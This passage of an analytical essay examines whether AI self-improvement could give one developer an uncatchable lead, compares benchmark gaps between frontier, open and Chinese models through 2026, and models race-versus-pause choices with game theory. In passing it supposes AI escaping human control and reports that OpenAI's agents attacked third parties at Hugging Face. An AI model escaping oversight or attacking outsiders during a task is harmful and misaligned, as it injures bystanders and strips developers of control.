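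Still, a lead of the same number of months might become large enough to win a war, as in Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War. Kokotajlo also guesses that a lead worth 30 years of ordinary progress is enough for one side to dominate. By that guess, a four-month lead would be enough if progress were 100 times faster than usual, but not if it were only 10 times faster.

Much therefore depends on whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down. In Davidson's 2023 model, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even without new chips, because better software lets the same chips do more research. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Davidson put the chance of acceleration at about 65%, and guessed that it would multiply efficiency by 100 to 1,000 before returns fell too far.

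For example, suppose AI does all the research, r is 2, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take 40 months. At that point a follower four months behind has almost finished its sixth doubling, and the leader is 17 times as efficient. But if r is ½, the first three doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, which is the kind of linear progress Lambert expects. By the third doubling, a four-month lead puts the leader only about 6% ahead.

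Even the 17-fold advantage may be temporary. If the leader's software stops improving after a thousandfold gain, the follower reaches the same level four months later. To stay ahead, the leader has to use those four months to lengthen its lead or to stop the follower.

### What could change the length of the gap

A leading developer can turn profits into computing power, and its reputation helps it attract researchers and investors. Aschenbrenner expects something similar for countries. In the *The Free World Must Prevail* section of Situational Awareness, he writes that robots and automated labour could make an economy grow by tens of percent a year. After ten years, an economy growing at 30% a year would be about 14 times larger, while one growing at 3% would be about a third larger. However, a rival would also have those ten years to copy the robots.

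A leader can also keep its best models to itself. Field describes a possible "incentive flip", in which a model becomes worth more to a company for internal research than as a product. One person he interviewed estimated that $100,000 of computing power might produce research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only four expected a full public release.

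A leader may also be able to hold rivals back. Kokotajlo notes that large companies often lobby for regulations that make it harder for others to enter their market. Governments can also hold back foreign competitors. The June 2026 US order restricting foreign nationals' access covered Anthropic's two newest frontier models, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

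Rivals can still catch up because knowledge spreads. Employees change companies, researchers publish ideas, and several teams often discover the same thing independently. Distillation copies part of a model's ability, and stealing the model gets all of it. Theft becomes more tempting as progress speeds up, because a four-month lead then contains more to steal, but spies would have less time to steal it. Kokotajlo thinks one reason no country achieved world domination during the industrial revolution is that rivals had decades to steal ideas from an entire economy.

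Shared discoveries can shrink a lead as research speeds up. In an invented example, the leader has 120 secret ideas and its rival learns 30 new ideas a month, so the rival needs four months to match what the leader knows now. If public research speeds up until everyone learns 300 ideas a month, and the leader still has only 120 secrets, its lead falls to 12 days. The leader avoids this only if its own secret discoveries also speed up. Kokotajlo therefore came to think that a decisive advantage was much less likely when many organisations share in the progress. He still thought that a single company would probably have enough of an advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

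### Could a follower use the leader's own AI?

The economist Parker Whitfill has raised a more direct objection. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and move ahead of OpenAI, having spent far less on research because it never had to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. OpenAI would need a legal or technical way to stop competitors from using GPT-8 like this, and Whitfill doubts that anyone has explained one.

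The objection is right about the cost, but the claim that the follower would be ahead goes too far. OpenAI would have GPT-8 before its customers did, along with the data and methods used to build it, and could start work on GPT-9 earlier. A follower with no more computing power than OpenAI would need better ideas or better luck to finish first. But it could stay close behind at a much lower cost, so the lead would not be impossible to close.

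The main reply is that OpenAI might not release GPT-8 at all. It could use the model internally and sell a weaker one, or a model that is very good at a narrow range of tasks, or products that the AI has made. It could also limit how much each customer uses the model, since running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI already withholds something for a similar reason. When it released its first reasoning model, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, and Pachocki says that preventing distillation was a secondary reason for this. (The main one was to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring.)

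If the leader releases each model only once the next is working internally, a follower that relies on released models stays at least a generation behind. But by waiting, the leader gives up income it needs to buy chips. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that holding a model back is expensive because AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year. Rivals could also win the leader's customers by selling their own best models. Withholding is therefore easiest for a developer with other income, a patient government behind it, or a lead so large that even its weaker models outsell everyone else's.

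### What an uncatchable lead would require

For self-improvement to produce a lead that rivals could not close, all of these conditions would have to hold:

1. AI does enough of the research, including choosing what to try, that human work no longer holds back the pace.
2. Returns stay high long enough for a small head start to become a large advantage, using only the computing power that the leader has or can get.
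3. The leader keeps most of its gains secret, so that rivals cannot distil, steal, hire or rediscover them in time.
4. No rival with similar or greater computing power starts its own loop soon afterwards, or the leader can stop one that does.
5. The leader turns its temporary advantage into something lasting, such as military superiority or control of the chip supply. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.
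6. The leader keeps control of its AI, as Good's remark about docility implies. Anthropic warns that small faults in today's models could compound as they build their successors, until people lose control of them. The AI might then have an uncatchable lead, but its developer would not.

If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all six would be about 12%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. These percentages are only illustrative, and any long list of conditions makes an outcome look unlikely. Very fast progress would make several of the conditions more likely at once, because rivals would have less time to copy the leader or build their own loop. It would also leave the leader less time to make sure it still controlled its AI.

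## Have the leaders pulled away so far?

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic told potential investors that it expected the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". TechCrunch obtained the pitch deck that April. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion on Claude-Next, a model meant to be ten times more powerful than those of the day, and it thought such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy.

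A company raising money has an obvious reason to tell investors that this is their last chance, but Anthropic was not alone in thinking this way. In an internal email quoted by VentureBeat, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that when the industry suddenly shifts to a new technology, the first company to introduce a product "is the long-term winner just because they ...".

Schillace's rule has done badly. OpenAI got started first with ChatGPT, but by May 2026 Anthropic's rise had left OpenAI "playing catch-up", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's forecast is harder to judge because it concerns the models that come after those of 2025 and 2026, and it leaves open how many companies would be ahead. If the forecast period starts with the best models of 2025, rivals have had a year to catch up and several have done so, but if it starts with those of 2026, the next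 cycle has hardly begun.

In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, thought it was fairly clear that no company had pulled away. "Doomer narratives were wrong", he wrote in a post reproduced in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. He said that five major American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier, so no single one held all the power, and that open models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. He acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

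He also pointed out that models could not set their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their work. This is more relevant than the number of competitors to whether a lead could become uncatchable, because it was a reason to doubt that AI would soon improve itself. But it has held up less well, since Anthropic's agents have now designed and run a whole series of experiments, although people chose the problem.

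### First place since late 2025

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, its Capabilities Index. On this index, Google took first place in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI took it in December with GPT-5.2, Google regained it in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI regained it in March with GPT-5.4 Pro. The last three leads were about a point or less, well within the uncertainty of the scores.

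Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, has its own Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. Anthropic was in front on each of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | First place | Best scores from other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, 65 | OpenAI, about 60 |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 5, 61 | OpenAI, 59; Moonshot, 57; Meta and SpaceXAI, 54 |
| 1–2 September | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, 61; Z.ai (Zhipu), 60; Google, 59 |
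| November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second; Meta's Muse Wonder, 44 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because Artificial Analysis revises the index as models master the tests. The same model, Fable 5, scored 64.9 when Artificial Analysis (2026) first tested it in June, 60 in the August comparison and 62 in Artificial Analysis' September results.

Meta's history is the best evidence here that a company can fall behind and return. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, March 2025) counted it among four American companies at the frontier. Meta then went a year without releasing a frontier model. Its next, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and was behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). On the scale used in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark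 1.2* (2026), Meta gained 11 points in the next four months. By early September, Artificial Analysis rated it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Few companies could afford to do this, however.

### How many months behind are open and Chinese models?

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so estimates of how far open models lag and how far China lags tend to overlap. Epoch AI estimated the open-model lag by taking the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and finding the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, slightly longer than the three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025.

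Epoch AI used a lenient rule to decide when an open model had caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, the gap is six months.

DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that it was about 3 to 6 months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 and put the gap at about eight months. CAISI (2026) attributes the difference to the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 did about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

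The gap CAISI found between V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the test. Both models scored 96% on competition mathematics problems, but on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. A developer can tune its model to public tests or accidentally train on their answers, but it can't do either with a test it has never seen. CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the contest, but it chose its tests before it knew the results, so its figure is probably the better guide to V4's general ability.

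Estimates for hacking ability fall in a similar range. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found open models 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates that America is about seven months ahead of China, and thinks the lead may be growing.

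The lag is about four to eight months, and the evidence shows no clear trend. That is short by the standards of most industries, but long enough for the leader to earn most of the premium on a new model.

### Kimi K3

For a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the lag seemed to have vanished. In blind tests by the evaluator Arena, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website or program that users see. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40% less than that model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the American lead of six to 12 months "may have collapsed".

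Kimi K3 alarmed Sacks. "This is how you lose the AI race", he wrote, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, and he blamed American regulation for slowing the country's developers. A year earlier, he had welcomed a crowded frontier. The two positions are consistent if the main concern is which country wins, because five American rivals prevent a monopoly without helping China. But someone worried mainly about one developer dominating everyone should have found Kimi K3 reassuring.

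A week after the release, British and American government testers published a less dramatic result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It didn't use any of them to gain full control, meaning the ability to run any code, whereas the best models did so with about 20.

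Both sets of results can be right, because Kimi K3 matched the leaders at some things that customers pay for but was well behind at a skill that armies and spies want. On the Intelligence Index, which covers many kinds of work, it scored 57 to Opus 5's 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). A company choosing a supplier might reasonably ignore a difference that would matter to a defence ministry.

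Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, using millions of exchanges with them as training data. If Kimi K3 owes much of its ability to distillation, Moonshot's closeness to the leaders depends partly on American companies continuing to sell access to their best models. If Moonshot could have built K3 without those models, the leaders can do less to stop the gap from closing.

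### Why the scores can mislead

A test stops measuring the distance between two models once both get nearly everything right, which now happens quickly. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model it introduced in September scored 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. No later model can beat 100%, so followers will appear to close in on the leader on that test even if the leader is moving away.

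Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests, which revealed differences that the old ones had hidden. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 at the start of September, five points below the leader. On a later version of the index it scores 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6 Astra, which dates from about the same time, 20 points higher, at 57. Meta had probably been further behind in September than the scores suggested, so Muse Wonder's 44 in November was not a sudden collapse.

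Rankings of public models also leave out the ones that developers keep back, so a follower that matches the best public model may still be some way behind the best one overall. At the end of May 2026, Anthropic was letting only a select group use its Mythos model, to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, because it feared what hackers would do with it, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5, which went on sale in June, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Nobody could test Mythos 5 independently. When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request, testers could have the older Opus 4.8 answer instead, which happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

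A developer can also be only a few months behind and still have a much less capable model, as with the two developers four months apart in the earlier example. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5, which had just come out, scored 60 on the same scale, nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

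Similarly, the average four-month lag that Epoch AI found corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lenient rule for catching up explains some of this mismatch, but even the stricter rule gives a lag of only six months.

### Computing power is less equal than scores

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It is one of the largest in China, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its capacity at only about 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The same source reports that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, and that Huawei will produce less than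 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggled chips may have made up about a third of China's total by the end of 2025.

The difference between the largest sites is likely to grow. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about 1.7 times its present size. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site would have more than four times today's record capacity by then, and Horinger would have about 3% as much. China could build a bigger site elsewhere, however.

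So far, this inequality in computing power has had a surprisingly small effect on scores. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about one-eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5, which was less than six months older. Grok 4 took nearly eight times as much computing power as GPT-5 and scored 147. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but differences this large would remain despite sizeable errors. Even the giant training run described in Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck, at 10²⁵ operations, was less than twice the size of Kimi K2.5's.

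Followers can use less computing power by reusing the leader's discoveries and outputs, whereas the leader needs chips for many experiments, most of which fail. A shortage of computing power therefore does less harm to a company that is catching up than to one that wants to take the lead.

### Are two companies separating from the rest?

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in September 2026 that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate progress at the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. He cited their revenues and benchmark scores, but thought the best evidence was AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. He also considered China too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. If he is right about the two companies, a freeze would preserve their lead.

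Revenue and spending figures support his view. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI, and revenue pays for chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be increasing their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. RAND's "decisive economic advantage" would begin this way, with customers funding the investment that keeps rivals behind.

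The November scores also fit his view, since Muse Wonder was 21 points below Fable 5.2. But that score is for the standard Muse Wonder, not Muse Wonder Full, which Meta introduced alongside it. One company's result also can't show that everyone else has fallen behind. Google had the highest score on Epoch AI's index as recently as February.

Google and Meta are the main reason to doubt that the gap will last. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A company with its own data centres and a large advertising income can afford several disappointing models in a row, as Meta has shown. The Chinese developers are in a weaker position, because export controls limit the chips they can buy however much money they raise.

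The evidence up to the end of 2026 therefore counts against the strong reading of Anthropic's forecast, that the best companies of 2025 would already be out of reach. Several developers have stayed within months of the leader, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held first place at some point since November 2025. Two companies may now be moving ahead, but a few months of scores on a changing index are weak evidence that the others can't catch up.

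This evidence doesn't settle what would happen if AI took over the research completely. Goldstein and Salib describe races with "momentum", in which each step ahead is worth more than the one before, and they expect AI to become such a race only if there is a takeoff. Every recovery so far happened while people still chose the direction of research and the leaders sold models fairly close to their best. A leader with fully automated researchers could have less reason to sell its best model, and the number of researchers it could run would depend on its chips. China's disadvantage in chips, which scores have understated so far, would then matter much more.

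## When is going fast in a developer's own interest?

People can race even when racing isn't rewarded. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, gives the example of chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, several companies may be hurrying to build powerful AI even though hurrying isn't the best selfish choice for any of them. In Time in 2023, Grace argued that advanced AI itself may win the contest, and that this "can make rushing the losing move".

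Grace later compared the developers to cities racing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and if they hold soldiers, a city gains nothing by bringing one in first.

The distinction matters because a developer that believes it has to win can use that belief to excuse putting other people at risk, and to dismiss any agreement on the grounds that its rivals will never stop. Whether either excuse is valid depends on the developers' incentives, which can't be inferred from other companies' speed alone.

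### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had held back. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, describes an ordinary arms race this way. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds while the other doesn't takes the other's ten units of wealth. In the table, A's payoff comes first:

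| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gains 9 by building and nothing by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. A therefore builds, and so does B, and each ends up 1 worse off than if both had held back. A promise to hold back would not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

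Grace then adds the danger of AI. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players ten units. Otherwise the old rules apply:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Now A does best by copying B. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone. Both players prefer to hold back together, and neither gains by cheating, but each has to trust the other to do the same.

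With Grace's payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, building is a mistake even if the other player builds. These thresholds are high because disaster in this example is only slightly worse than victory is good.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post by someone who teaches philosophy, works out how the lower threshold depends on the stakes. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt at a 50% risk of doom. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10% risk is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. This threshold compares building alone with nobody building, so it doesn't depend on how bad losing to the rival would be. How bad losing would be does affect how much trust each side needs before it holds back.

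Most people would probably say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But a commenter on the post pointed out that the person deciding may see it differently. Someone who hopes AI will cure ageing might expect to die without it, and so would have much more to gain from building it quickly.

### When speed pays

In both games the players either build or don't, and if both hold back nobody comes second. Real developers usually choose between going fast and going somewhat slower, and somebody still wins. Grace's article in Time lists what matters in that choice, including how much safety a slower pace buys and whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster. A simple formula combines these:

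Payoff = (1 − p)[qW + (1 − q)L] − pD

Here q is the developer's chance of coming first, W is the value of first place to the developer, and L is the value of second place. The chance of a disaster is p, and D is the developer's own loss from the disaster, which may be much less than the loss to everyone else.

Suppose that speeding up raises the chance of winning by Δq and the chance of disaster by Δp, while the rival's speed stays the same. Speeding up pays if

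(1 − p − Δp)Δq(W − L) > Δp[qW + (1 − q)L + D]

The left side is the benefit of a better chance at first place, which counts only if there is no disaster. The right side is the added chance of disaster multiplied by what the developer would lose in a disaster, which is the income it could otherwise expect plus the damage.

The following examples use invented numbers. First place is worth 100, and the developer starts with a 50% chance of winning and a 5% chance of disaster. Speeding up raises its chance of winning to 70%.

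| Situation | Value of second place | Cost of disaster to the developer | Added risk, in percentage points | Payoff at normal speed | Payoff when faster | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform race | 60 | 100 | 5 | 71.0 | 69.2 | −1.8 |
| Arms race | 0 | 100 | 5 | 42.5 | 53.0 | +10.5 |
| Arms race with more dangerous haste | 0 | 100 | 12 | 42.5 | 41.1 | −1.4 |
| Platform race in which others bear the harm | 60 | 0 | 5 | 76.0 | 79.2 | +3.2 |

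The same speedup that benefits a developer in the arms race harms it in the platform race, because a platform company has less to gain by overtaking its rival and more to lose in a disaster. In these examples, speeding up is in a developer's interest in the platform race only if it adds less than about 4 percentage points of risk, compared with about 11 points in the arms race.

Winner-take-all stakes are therefore not enough to make speed worthwhile. Someone who believes second place is worthless still needs to know how much danger the extra speed adds and how bad the disaster would be. If the developer's loss from the disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, speeding up would be worthwhile even in the arms race only if it added less than about 1.8 points of risk.

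A developer can also be reckless in a platform race. If a disaster would cost the developer only its own income, speeding up is profitable until it adds almost 9 points of risk. This can happen when the victims are outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September 2026, Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional, wrote in The New Indian Express that customers' choices don't reflect harm like this, because the agents attacked third parties. David Sacks thinks that legal liability already gives developers a reason to avoid misaligned AI. Sinha agrees that liability is the right tool but notes that it works only after the harm has happened. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a very large disaster would still cost it less than the harm done.

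Extinction is different, because executives and investors would die with everyone else. But they may still accept more risk than the public would, since they stand to gain more by winning. Grace points out that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to those seeking a fortune or fame from it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that developers would find it easier to hold back if they counted other people's losses as well as their own.

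But the rival may speed up too. If it does so by the same amount, each developer again has a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster reaches 15%. In the arms-race example, each developer's payoff then falls from 42.5 to 27.5, but a developer that stayed slow against a fast rival would get only 17. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gains 10.5 by speeding up, whatever the other does, yet together they lose 30 if both do. In the platform example, a developer loses 1.8 by speeding up even if its rival has already done so.

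### The argument against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race would not be in any country's interest, including the winner's. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. The argument begins with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race seem to have in mind, and then changes one payoff at a time:

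| What happens | Supporters' view | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race because racing increases several dangers. AI might escape human control, or a small group might use it to seize power. A country about to lose the race might start a war while it still could. If AI made it easier to find nuclear submarines, governments might fear losing their ability to retaliate and so keep their missiles ready for immediate launch. Better techniques for making AI obey its makers would address the danger of AI escaping control but not, by themselves, the other dangers.

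A race also makes safety research less useful. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Tests that show a model is dangerous do little good if its developer can't stop without falling too far behind.

The payoff for racing alone falls because the winner might not dominate. Its lead might be too small, or a rival might steal its model or attack the data centres that run it. Finally, the payoff for holding back together rises because countries that cooperate could share safety research and reduce the risk of war. This change turns the game into a stag hunt.

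Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. Even after the payoffs are adjusted for the risks and the doubts about domination, a country does equally well by racing or holding back when its rival holds back, and better by racing when its rival races. Racing is still never the worse choice, so their case against it depends on the benefits of cooperation, and they don't estimate how likely countries are to cooperate to the extent needed.

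But the argument could be stronger at an earlier step. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the dangers of a race only when both countries take part, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. If this danger lowered the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2, the game would already be a stag hunt, even without adding the benefits of cooperation.

### Four outcomes in the KU Leuven model

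Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) quantify a similar argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They work mainly at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Dung co-wrote both this paper and *Against racing to AGI*, so the two are not fully independent.

In their model, each of two countries either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which harms both countries equally. If a pausing country wins, there is no such risk. Four things determine what each country should do:

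- How far one country is ahead of the other.
- How much better it is to win than to lose. A safe win is worth 1, and when the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0.
- How bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence, on the same scale. The cost can be greater than 1, since a catastrophe may be worse than a win is good.
- How uncertain the technology is. With more uncertainty, the country that is ahead, or that cuts corners, is less sure to win.

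In this model, a country that pauses continues development but takes every precaution. It can still win, but less often. When two equal countries compete with little uncertainty, a racing country beats a pausing one 82% of the time.

The model has four possible outcomes, depending on how harmful losing control would be. The figures below come from the formulas in the paper's appendix, for the case where the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty.

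| Outcome | What the countries do | Cost of losing control when they are equal | Cost when one is a 90% favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below about 1 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | About 1 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

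Trust has the same structure as the stag hunt. Subversion arises because a leader likely to win anyway gains little by cutting corners, while a laggard has hardly any chance unless it does. In the 90% example, the laggard wins 10% of the time if both pause, but 33% of the time if it races while the leader pauses.

Restraint is easier when second place is worth more, even if the technology is just as dangerous. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, two equal countries leave Preemption once the harm from losing control reaches 0.8, about half the earlier figure. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because a country that cuts corners then beats a careful one only 68% of the time.

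Sinha uses the model to criticise Amodei's plan to slow AI development while restricting China's access to chips. He calls the plan a case of Subversion, in which the laggard will stop only if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not if it has fewer chips. He is right about the laggard's choice, because a weaker laggard has less chance of winning safely and so is even more tempted to race. But a weaker laggard is also less dangerous. If chip controls turned the leader from a 90% favourite into a 99% favourite, a racing laggard would beat a pausing leader only 4% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 5% to less than 1%.

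The model leaves out some important features of the real contest. It has only two players, each chooses once, and the contest ends as soon as one country succeeds. It also assumes that a country can speed up only by giving up safety. A real developer might also speed up by buying more chips, with much less added danger. The 15% figure is the researchers' own interpretation of surveys that asked about different kinds of catastrophe.

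Even if the model is right, governments act on the danger they perceive, which may be much lower than the real one. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concludes that today's investment and rhetoric suggest that the major powers still see more benefit than cost in racing. The essay also says the perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, polls and new government institutes. But these are weak evidence of how the people who will decide see that cost. According to Sinha, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's essay. Someone who believes that, and also that "whoever wins AI wins", holds both beliefs that lead to Preemption.

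### "They will race anyway"

The usual reply is that holding back alone achieves nothing, because a rival will race anyway. People can make this argument while accepting the danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a contest in which each side compares leading with following. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower alike, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and only the fear of coming second remains. Tan calls the result the "Suicide Region". *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes it as the range in which both sides have a strategic incentive to race even though the race has negative value for them once the danger is taken into account.

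An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same point more simply, arguing that everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets supremacy. In the formula above, this amounts to assuming that the rival has already made p high and the developer's own haste doesn't raise it further, so Δp is zero. Speeding up is then in the developer's interest whenever first place is worth more than second, however terrible the disaster would be.

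The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes at length, adds that a country that held back could not retaliate if a rival secretly built an AGI it could control. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and strike back if attacked. But Ash thinks that building AGI and using it are the same act, so the country that held back would already have lost.

This reply is weak because it assumes that a developer's own haste adds no danger. If each developer's haste adds the same amount of risk whatever its rival does, as in the formula's examples, the rival's behaviour makes no difference to the choice. "They will race anyway" is then no reason to speed up, even though it is true. In the arms-race example, when haste adds 12 points of risk, a developer loses 1.4 by speeding up whether its rival is slow or fast.

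The reply works only if a developer adds less risk by speeding up when its rival has already done so. If the first developer to speed up adds 12 points of risk and the other adds only 5, the first still loses 1.4 by speeding up, but the other then gains 9.1 by following. The developers are then in a stag hunt, where each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

How much danger a second hurried project adds depends on what could go wrong. If the danger is an AI that nobody can control, and a rival is about to build one anyway, another project may make little difference. But if each company's agents can escape separately, or criminals can misuse each company's models, every hurried project adds its own risk. The attack on Hugging Face was this kind of accident, and a more careful OpenAI might have prevented it however fast Anthropic was going.

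The KU Leuven model gives the reply more support. When two equal countries compete for a winner-take-all prize, pausing together makes sense if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only if it would be at least 8.9 times as bad. The country that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but reduces the total risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival usually wins and still takes the risk. A government that thinks losing control means extinction might still pause alone, but one that expects a serious, recoverable accident would not.

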